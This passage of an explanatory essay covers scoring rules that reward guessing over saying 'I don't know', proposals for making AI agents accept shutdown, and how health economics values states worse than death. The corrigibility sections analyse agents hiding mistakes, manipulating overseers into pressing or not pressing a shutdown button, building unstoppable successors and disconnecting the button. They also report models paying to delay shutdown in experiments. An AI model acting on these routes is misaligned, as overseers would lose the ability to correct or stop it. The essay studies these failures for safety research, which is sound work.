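The bias doesn't explain every finding about GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on wrong ones, and found the same trends when it repeated the comparison with the corrected algorithm. Researchers also still reward length deliberately. *RPO* (2026), a faster way to train reasoning models, adds a reward that takes account of each response's length within its group. Two small models trained with this reward were more accurate than with GRPO or DAPO, and their performance sometimes fell without it.

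### "I don't know" as an exit

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or give up. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing scores better than giving up for any p above 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth gives some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer with invented details.

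The training rewards described above also give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, −1 in DAPO and 0 in the Dr. GRPO experiments. A short guess therefore never scores lower than giving up.

Kalai and colleagues propose to make a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the designers want the model to have before it answers. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. Answering is then worth

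p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.) Designers can get the same incentives without negative scores by giving t points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which amounts to choosing a terminal value for giving up.

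They also want the test to state the penalty in the question. If it is hidden, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust to it, so the same model could in principle be the best at every threshold.

### Does the threshold rule work?

The rule assumes that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still had negative scores, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

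The stated penalty did change which methods looked worthwhile. In one method, each model answered twice and gave up if its answers disagreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this reduced accuracy from 49% to 42% on the ordinary test, so a company choosing methods by accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, the same method raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, one of Google's smaller models, only partly follows a stated confidence threshold for answering. A rise of one percentage point in the model's confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. When the instructions gave no threshold, the model tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%.

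Another objection is that no single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues contrast made-up acronyms with made-up lift capacity limits, where a mistake could hurt someone. They concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a model may do well on tests where the penalty is stated and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. Their three categories also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess", which can be more useful than an unqualified guess or a refusal.

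Kalai and colleagues propose the rule for tests. Used as a training reward, it could cause termination bias. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, a model that solves 20% of its problems early in training would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 per attempt, compared with 0 for giving up. It might learn to give up on every problem before it could improve. Designers could start with a small penalty and raise it as the model gets better.

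### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. The lowest rates in autumn 2026 were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. The 51% figure comes from an older set of questions, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's.

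The firm's main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is a penalty of 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have been wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly two thirds of those it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon is behind on accuracy but ahead on net score, and at a penalty of 3 the same answers would give it about 45 points and Fable about 2. (Either model might answer differently if it knew the penalty.)

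These rates count wrong answers, not all of which are guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model may be repeating a common misconception, or may have given a correct answer in a form the answer key doesn't list.

The rates also don't establish that scoring makes models guess. The proof shows which behaviour a test rewards, but companies train their models on much else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues identify an earlier cause, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text and hasn't yet been scored for answering or giving up. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage.

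## Compensating an AI for being shut down

A language model can end its own run by writing a stop token, but sometimes a person has to end the run because the system is doing something its designers didn't intend. The objective needs a value for that ending too. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for a value that would give the agent no reason to interfere with the shutdown. They call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off.

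### One score for working and another for stopping

Their model has three steps. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's objective combines two *utility functions*, which are rules for scoring outcomes. One scores ordinary work and applies if nobody presses the button. The other applies if somebody does, and scores shutting down higher than carrying on.

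Once somebody has pressed the button, this agent shuts down, even if the score for doing so is very low, because carrying on scores lower still. Before that, the size of the score matters. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with a probability of 50%. By giving up 1 unit of its work, the agent can lower that probability to 10%, perhaps by hiding a mistake, or raise it to 90%, perhaps by making one. These are the expected values:

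| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent scores 0 for being shut down, it does best by hiding its mistakes, and if it scores 20, it does best by making some. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, a low enough score causes the first failure and a high enough score causes the second. They consider the second potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

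In this example, any score between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe. If interfering reduces the agent's reward by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. An AI that is good at finding ways to influence people that sacrifice little reward therefore needs a score that is almost exactly right. The right score also changes during the run. If the agent wins a lottery and its work is now worth 1,000, a score of 10 is far too low.

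### Paying the agent what it loses

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already proposed a score that adjusts itself. Armstrong imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that loses by being destroyed has a reason to take control of the detonator before it betrays anyone. If it is indifferent to the explosion, it lacks that reason, and any betrayal will probably come while the detonator still works.

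The method, known as *utility indifference*, pays the agent a compensating reward when it is shut down. Let V be the value the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and S the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. When somebody presses, the agent also receives

f = V − S.

If the probability of a press is p, the agent's total expected value is

(1 − p)V + p(S + f) = (1 − p)V + pV = V.

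The probability has cancelled out, so the agent won't give up any of V to change it. In the example, V is 10, so the payment is 10 if S is 0 and −10 if S is 20. After the lottery win, the payment rises with V. The payment doesn't stop the agent from shutting down, because its size is already fixed when the agent chooses its last action.

The agent therefore gets its continuation value whether or not anyone stops it. Bootstrapping at an emergency stop, as Pronovost and colleagues do, has the same effect.

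Armstrong's version uses a random event, such as a quantum measurement, to trigger the explosives. This keeps the probability fixed and prevents the AI from working out in advance that the explosives are certain to go off. If it could work that out, V would be the value of an impossible outcome and the calculation would divide zero by zero. Armstrong warns that an AI that rewrites its own objective might keep the compensation but undermine its purpose, for example by raising the value of betrayal in situations that the compensation doesn't cover.

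### What a compensated agent ignores

V is the agent's expected value *if nobody presses the button*. An agent that maximizes V judges its actions only by how well they turn out in that case. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the agent learns whether somebody has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that is sure nobody will.

In their example, the agent is about to write software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines stop when somebody presses the button, at a tiny cost in time. With some illustrative numbers:

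| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses (V) | 99.99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses (S) | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Payment (V − S) | 99.99 | 1,000,100 |
| Total in either case | 99.99 | 100 |

The designers have set an enormous penalty for machines that keep running after a shutdown, but the agent's compensation for being shut down cancels it. The agent therefore builds machines that nobody can stop, because doing so leaves it with 0.01 more reward. The same reasoning applies to any successor the agent builds.

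It also applies to the button itself. An agent that plans as though nobody will ever press the button has no reason to repair it, or to spend even a minute telling its overseers something that would help them decide whether to press it. The agent doesn't gain by deceiving them about whether to stop it, but compensation gives it no reason to keep them well informed.

A stranger failure arises because V is the agent's expected reward if the button is not pressed. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected reward from just watching is 5. The agent could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so V is 10. The agent now gets 10 from the coin after heads and 10 in compensation after tails, which doubles its expected reward without changing the coin's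 odds.

Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". On a larger scale, an agent could take wild gambles and arrange to have itself shut down whenever one failed. An agent that couldn't reach the button could commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues suggest that it might help to base the compensation on what would have happened if the button hadn't been pressed, instead of only on cases where it isn't pressed. They think the problem of successors is harder. A later version of Armstrong's method avoids it, but still makes the agent take bad gambles.

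Even if the compensation were set perfectly, designers would still need to define shutting down. An AI in charge of a half-finished building might endanger people if it stopped every crane at once, but it might need to keep running for days to take the building down safely.

### Refusing for free

In 2025 Hudson proposed a related method, the *corrigibility transformation*, which avoids managing the news. At every step the agent can refuse any shutdown request without penalty. The designers estimate what each action would be worth if the agent refused all requests, and give the agent that amount as an immediate reward. They add a small bonus if it accepts requests. The agent maximizes only the reward for the current step.

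In the earlier example, it is worth 10 to the agent to do its work and refuse requests. Interfering with the button and refusing is worth 9, because interfering lowers the reward by 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the best choice is to do its work and accept requests, which is worth 10.1. The agent gains nothing by preventing a request, because its reward is calculated as though the request would have no effect, and nothing by provoking one, because it gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives. In the coin example, the arm is now useless, since the agent's reward is calculated as though it would refuse the arm's request and still be left with tails.

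Hudson proves that the transformed agent does as well on its original goal as an ordinary agent when nobody asks it to stop. The proof assumes that the agent's goal doesn't itself change how the world responds. The basic method doesn't cover successors, so Hudson adds an extension for them. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) counts Hudson's method among only three shutdown proposals with experimental support, although his experiments are preliminary and use small grids.

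The estimates are hard to get. To learn what refusing is worth, the agent needs experience in an environment where refusing works, which is risky anywhere except in a simulation. Hudson suggests starting from a model that already knows a lot about the world. The method also requires training to produce an agent that cares only about its immediate reward.

### Interruptions and the off-switch game

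Orseau and Armstrong's work on *safe interruptibility* (2016) deals with a person temporarily taking control of an AI. An algorithm that learns from the actions it actually took may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each step from the best action available next, even if a person forces a different one, so interruptions don't lower its estimates. This guarantee assumes that the agent doesn't model interruptions, but a capable AI probably would.

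The *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is another approach. The AI's goal is to do what a person wants, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, and only the person knows which. Going ahead is worth 0 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 5 on average, because the person will allow the plan if it's good and stop it if it's bad. The AI needs no compensation to leave the switch alone, because it learns something useful from the person's decision.

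Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this only works if the truth is among the possibilities the AI considers. (In CIRL, the theory behind the off-switch game, an AI learns a person's goals by working with them.) In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI believes the bad version of the risky route is worth +54.

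An AI with this error prefers the risky route in both versions, so an order to shut down can't change its choice. It causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. All the other cases together contribute at most 1.45.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Forcing the AI to obey the button.** The person can now get an average of 0.9, but only if the AI can't avoid the place where the button works. If it can, the losses return.
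- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty AI stops, but so does the working one, and nothing gets done.
- **A compensating reward.** Carey sets it to what the AI expects to earn once it has reached the button. This works if avoiding the button costs the AI a little. It fails if avoiding the button brings a small gain, for example because the AI can use the button's parts for something else.

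Carey accepts that the guarantee holds when the AI's model of the person's goals has no errors. But a shutdown button is meant for cases where something else has already gone wrong.

### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. People would put obstacles between the AI and shutdown, then remove them in return for useful work. The idea resembles the tripwire that Martin and colleagues based on negative rewards, but here the AI has a reason to do something useful before it is shut down.

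They give three arguments for it. First, shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing, and designers can train for it directly by putting a button in the training environment and rewarding the AI for pressing it. Second, an AI can complete the goal. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might keep counting them, or make more in case it had miscounted, whereas an AI that has shut down can do nothing further. Third, an obstacle to reaching the button can serve as an alarm. If designers are worried about hacking, they can lock the button in a safe that only a hacker could open. An AI that learns to hack will then use the skill to switch itself off.

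The main objection is that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, the same failure that Soares and colleagues found with high shutdown scores. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures so that its users will turn it off.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a flaw in the obstacles, and a fairly safe one to discover, because the AI ends up switched off and its designers can try again. The next version could face a slow shutdown, which first cuts its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone. Behaving badly would then be a worse way for the AI to get shut down than doing its work. Designers could also use such AIs only during development and deploy systems with other goals, although the deployed systems would lack the alarm. Goldstein and Robinson admit that it may be impossible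 to design good obstacles for a superintelligent AI.

The reply is convincing for an AI that gets people's attention with disturbing pictures. It is weaker for an AI whose quickest way to get attention is to cause a disaster, because the designers may not get a second attempt. Training could also produce a slightly different goal, such as pressing the shutdown button instead of shutting down. An AI with that goal would have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it forever.

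### Why useful agents care when they stop

Compensation and shutdown-seeking are both attempts to choose the right value for an ending. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that suggest why this is hard. The theorems apply to a wider class of agents than Soares and colleagues' results, which assume an agent that maximizes an expected score.

The first theorem shows that, under some conditions that seem mild, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one.

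The second shows that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* gives a simple version. Suppose an agent's job is to make money, so it prefers a long run that earns $4 to one that earns $3, and so on down to $1. If it is indifferent between the $2 run and a short run that ends in early shutdown, it must prefer the $3 and $4 runs to the short run, and the short run to the $1 run. It can be indifferent between the short run and at most one of the four long runs. In the other comparisons, it has a reason to delay or hasten shutdown.

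Long projects need patient agents, but according to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more reward it will give up now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. If shutdown is worth 0, an agent with a steady reward would give up ten times as much to prevent an immediate shutdown with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 as with γ = 0.9.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep working until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an AI that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

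That is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict catastrophe, which is Thorstad's main target. But it assumes the AI cares about people's wishes and understands them roughly correctly, whereas the AI with Carey's sign error draws the wrong conclusion from the request.

### Comparing only runs of the same length

Thornley's second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that whenever it has no preference between two options, slightly improving either one creates a preference. People's preferences often aren't like this. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none if the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

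*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to treat run length this way. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a *trajectory* is the agent's whole run up to its shutdown. The agent may prefer one 10-step run to another, but it has no preference between any 10-step run and any 20-step run, however much better one of them is. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

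Real actions usually lead to a mixture of possible lengths. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, a POST agent compares such actions without regard to how likely they make each length. In this example the agent can pay 1 to make an early shutdown less likely:

| | Leave the button alone | Pay 1 to delay shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a short run | 50% | 10% |
| Earnings if the run is short | 2 | 1 |
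| Earnings if the run is long | 10 | 9 |
| Expected earnings | 6 | 8.2 |

An ordinary agent gives up some reward to interfere with the button, because 8.2 is more than 6. A POST agent leaves the button alone, because it earns more that way whether the run is short or long. Thornley calls this behaviour *neutrality*. It doesn't depend on good values, so it should hold even for an agent that only wants to make paperclips. Nobody has to choose a value for the ending, because the agent never weighs a short run against a long one.

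Neutrality has an advantage over compensation because a neutral agent still gives weight to runs that end early, whereas a compensated agent plans as though nobody will press the shutdown button. If the neutral agent prefers short runs that leave a building site safe to short runs that don't, it has a reason to prepare for an early shutdown.

The argument requires that interfering with shutdown leave the agent worse off, and Thornley thinks people can ensure that it always does, at least slightly. If blocking the button made a neutral agent slightly better off however long it ran, the agent would block it, much like the AI in Carey's last example. Neutrality doesn't guarantee obedient successors either. A neutral agent would build successors, whether or not they could be stopped, if doing so made it better off however long it ran. Defenders of the proposal reply that exact copies would be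 neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't accept a loss to hide what it was building.

Another worry is that incomplete preferences are easy to exploit. Somebody with mint chocolate chip ice cream might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. An AI that noticed this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the AI can instead plan not to make the second swap, and stick to that plan.

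### Training an agent to vary its length

To make an agent choose lengths at random, designers have it repeat the same task many times and pay it less for choosing a length it has already chosen often. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices. The rule is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". On the i-th repetition, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

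Here n is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Dividing by m gives a perfect short run and a perfect long run the same reward before the other factor applies.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. It earns 1 on the first repetition. On the second, it earns about 0.95 if it chooses the same length again and about 1.05 if it switches. Over 32 repetitions, always choosing the same length earns a total of about 15.9, while tossing a fair coin each time earns a total of about 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, but an agent with no memory of its choices can't alternate.

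*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) first tried the rule on simple agents in small grids, where it worked. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on a wider range of grids and tested them on new ones. In one grid, the run ends after two steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds a third step. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 4 in a long one. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and always takes the most valuable coin it can reach.

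Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality by the randomness of the agent's choice between lengths, from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for an agent that is equally likely to choose either. Their agents scored 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another, about the score of an agent that chooses one length nearly four times in five. The team measures usefulness as the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Both sets of agents scored 0.74, which was 11% and 18% higher than the scores of agents trained with ordinary rewards. The team hadn't expected the improvement, and suspects that random choices stopped the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

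They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. On new kinds of problem, Qwen chose a long run 99.5% of the time before training and 49% afterwards, while Llama went from 79% to 50%. Both almost always avoided the bad options.

A harder test used problems like the one in the last table, where paying to delay shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for every length. The models hadn't trained on any problems of this type:

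| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Problems where paying was the model's most likely choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly carried over, but a fully neutral model would never give up score to influence shutdown, and a 30% or even 23% chance of doing so is far too high for a safety mechanism. Llama also went beyond neutrality, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length. Both models were choosing from a short list of options, which is much easier than noticing an opportunity to interfere in the middle of a long task.

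### The price of not caring

Thorstad points out that an agent can get a perfect usefulness score while collecting less than it could. In the grid with two coins, an ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4. The ideal neutral agent collects 4 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 3. Both get a perfect score. If the longer run offered a thousand coins, the neutral agent would still choose the short one half the time. Thorstad compares its reasoning to the argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off if you haven't paid. That argument is bad because not paying makes jail more likely.

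Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and plan to test how much neutral agents achieve overall. Thornley expects less coin-tossing in real use, where nearly every action leaves some chance of every run length and the agent can compare actions one length at a time. Even then, in the example with the 50% chance of a short run, the neutral agent expects to earn 6 when it could have had 8.2. The difference is a real loss if its owner would have welcomed the extra time. If "shutdown" includes accidents, the agent also won't give up anything to avoid being run over.

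Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how AIs would behave without such training. Some leading models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests. Thorstad notes that clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this resistance, and concludes that designers should establish how serious the problem is before they give up much to solve it. Thornley intends neutrality as a third line of defence, for an AI that has failed to learn both what people want and a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Tests on models that mostly follow instructions provide little evidence about how often such a defence would be needed.

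## How health measures score death

Thornley's neutral agent never weighs a short run against a long one, but a health service has to weigh shorter lives against longer ones when it chooses between a treatment that prolongs life and one that improves it. Health economists compare the two in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, by multiplying each year of life by a quality weight. Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0, so four years at 0.5 count the same as two years in full health.

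In Britain the weights usually come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A *value set* converts a patient's answers into a weight, based on the preferences of members of the public (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026). NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, then divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings.

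### Where the zero came from

*Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) traces the practice of scoring death as 0 to early attempts to measure a population's health. In 1970 Fanshel and Bush scored people by how well they could carry out daily activities. Death meant no functioning, so it scored 0 and nothing could score lower. Two years later Torrance and colleagues kept death at 0 but allowed negative scores for conditions worse than being dead, which left the scale with no lower limit.

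Sampson and colleagues think the zero was an arbitrary choice and want researchers to stop asking people to compare illnesses with being dead. They argue that a health service only needs to measure changes in QALYs. For that, equal distances on the scale must mean equal differences in health, but the zero can go anywhere, as it can on a thermometer. They suggest other reference points, such as the worst imaginable health, unconsciousness or sleep.

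Moving the zero works as long as the treatments leave patients alive for the same length of time. When they don't, it causes the same trouble as adding a constant to every reward, because a dead person must still get 0 QALYs (Sampson and colleagues accept this). Suppose the worst state has a weight of −0.5, and one treatment gives a patient an extra year at 0.5 while another raises a patient's weight from 0.2 to 0.7 for a year. Each brings 0.5 QALYs. Rescaling the weights so that the worst state is 0 and full health is still 1 makes the extra year worth 0.67 QALYs and the improvement worth 0.33. Sampson and colleagues reply that a measure of health needn't include people's preference for being alive, but a health service that pays for both kinds of treatment has to decide how much that preference counts.

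### Trading years of life

Most EQ-5D weights come from the *time trade-off*. An interviewer asks a person to choose between 10 years in a state of ill health and a shorter time, x years, in full health. The interviewer varies x until the person has no preference between the two, and the state's value is then x/10. If x is 7 at that point, the value is 0.7.

The method can't produce a negative value, because nobody can live for less than no time. Interviewers therefore begin with a sorting question, described in *Time trade-off*: would you rather die immediately or live in this state? Anyone who chooses death gets a different task. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* gives the usual version, a choice between immediate death and 10 − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. If the person has no preference, the second option must be worth 0, like death. With v as the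 state's value,

(10 − x)v + x = 0, so v = −x/(10 − x).

The Canadian interviewers changed x in steps of three months, so its highest value short of 10 was 9.75. Someone who gives this answer wants nine years and nine months of full health to make up for three months in the state, and the formula gives −39. That limit depends on the size of the steps, and would have been −119 with steps of one month.

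Many studies rescale the negative values by replacing v with v/(1 − v), which works out to −x/10:

| Years of full health needed (x) | Raw value | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −9 | −0.9 |
| 9.5 | −19 | −0.95 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 |

A value set averages many people's answers, and rescaling keeps one extreme answer from dominating the average. If nine people value a state at 0.5 and one values it at −39, the average is −3.45 before rescaling and 0.35 after.

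But rescaling also changes answers that weren't extreme. Suppose six people value a state at 0.4 and four at −1. Rescaling changes the −1s to −0.5, which raises the average from −0.16, worse than being dead, to 0.04, better than being dead. The rescaled values are also inconsistent with people's answers in the interview. Someone who gave −1 was indifferent between immediate death and five years in the state followed by five healthy years. At −0.5, those ten years are worth 2.5 QALYs more than death. The error always favours keeping people alive, so it is a form of survival bias.

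*What if 0 is not equal to 0?* calls the rescaling "rather arbitrary" and instead divides each person's answers by the largest loss of health that person reported, so that everyone's answers cover the same range. *Population preference values for health states*, a British study of leukaemia, replaced everything below −1 with −1 before averaging. This leaves moderate answers unchanged but treats −1 and −39 as the same. *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants* describes a doubt that neither method removes, about whether the two tasks measure on the same scale. The time in the state is always 10 years in the first task, but it shrinks as x grows in the second.

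The newer *composite* method keeps the time in the state at 10 years in both tasks. For a state worse than dead, the person considers 10 years of full health followed by 10 years in the state, and chooses how many years of full health, y, would be just as good. Then 10 + 10v = y, so v = (y − 10)/10. *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* uses this formula with steps of six months, each of which changes the value by 0.05. The lowest possible answer, y = 0, gives −1, so people who find a state far worse than that can't express it. Researchers had tried adding healthy years to the task for every state, but according to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, how they framed the question then strongly affected the answers, and people found the task difficult. The researchers went back to the ordinary task for states better than dead.

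### Five years at −0.2

Suppose a treatment keeps a patient alive for five years in a state with a value of −0.2. These are three ways of scoring those years, along with the gain from improving the patient's health during them:

| Scoring rule | Five years at −0.2 | Gain from raising −0.2 to −0.1 | Gain from raising −0.2 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep negative values | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Count negative values as 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
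| Count years of survival only | +5 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the measure, the same five years count as a harm, as neutral or as a large benefit. Counting negative values as 0 gives no value to pain relief for the patients who suffer most, unless the relief brings them above 0. Counting only survival, as some hospital targets and some rewards for learned treatment policies do, gives no value to any pain relief.

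If the negative values are kept, the total rises by 1 QALY if the patient dies at once, which many people find hard to accept. This result depends on the −0.2, which is an average of what members of the public imagined, and this patient may want very much to live.

### Do people think some states are worse than death?

In 2016 Emily Rubin and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a survey of 180 hospital patients aged 60 or older who had advanced cancer, severe heart failure or severe lung disease. According to The Penn Gazette, none had any limits on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records. The patients rated each of ten conditions as worse than death, neither better nor worse, or a little, somewhat or much better.

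Slightly more than half of the patients rated incontinence of bowel and bladder as worse than death, and a similar share said the same of depending on a breathing machine. The share rises to almost 70% when it includes patients who rated these conditions as equal to death, according to Quartz's *Four things dying people agree are as bad as or worse than death*. Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?* lists four more conditions that a majority rated as no better than death: being unable to get out of bed, constant confusion, depending on a feeding tube and needing care all the time. But fewer than 5% thought being in a wheelchair was worse than death, and more than three quarters thought constant moderate pain was better than death.

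Rubin gives reasons for caution about the survey in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a research centre at the university. Each question named a single problem, which makes people focus on it and forget the rest of life. When asked about incontinence, some patients may have pictured only that and others a general decline. Most weren't in the conditions they were rating, and people are poor at predicting how they will adapt. The survey also covered only one health system. Its scale had three options above death but only one below, so the answers couldn't be turned into values like −0.2.

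A smaller survey of people who had just had a stroke found much the same. In *Appraisal of Health States Worse Than Death in Patients with Acute Stroke* (2021), 66% of 80 patients rated reliance on a breathing machine as equal to or worse than death. The figures were 66% for a feeding tube, 62% for persistent confusion, 58% for being unable to communicate and 50% for incontinence. Black patients rated some of these conditions more favourably than white patients did.

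People who live in an extreme condition can see it very differently. Patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 of them in which 72% called themselves happy and 7% wished for euthanasia, although 58% didn't want resuscitation if their heart stopped. In another group of 39, nearly three quarters reported a stable or better quality of life six years later. Those who found the condition unbearable may have refused life support early on, so surveys of survivors probably make adaptation look more common than it is.

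People rate more health states as worse than dead when they imagine having a short time to live. *Does context matter?* reports an experiment in which people chose between descriptions of health. Without added context, British respondents' choices implied that 12.2% of EQ-5D states were worse than dead. The figure rose to 24.6% when respondents imagined having three months to live with little support. The share also at least doubled in Australia and Ireland.

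Seriously ill patients often change their minds about treatment, too. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked patients more than once about matters such as resuscitation, where they wanted to die, or whether they put longer life ahead of comfort. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their answers. Any single change counted, so studies with more interviews found more changes. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and found that 86% were consistent about the importance of comfort, but only 61% about the importance of extending life. Although these studies didn't ask patients to compare conditions with death, the changes they found make it risky to apply an answer from one interview to a decision months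 later.

### Death in clinical trials

Researchers who test treatments also have to decide how death compares with other outcomes. When fewer patients die, a trial needs more patients to detect a difference in deaths. *Re-analysis of ventilator-free days (VFD) in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) studies* explains that combining death with another outcome lets researchers run smaller trials.

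A common combined measure in intensive care is *ventilator-free days*, the number of days in the first 28 that a patient is alive and breathing without a machine. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients* gives the usual rule that patients score 0 if they die in hospital or spend 28 days or more on a ventilator. Saving a patient who then needs a ventilator for a month therefore does not raise a treatment's score.

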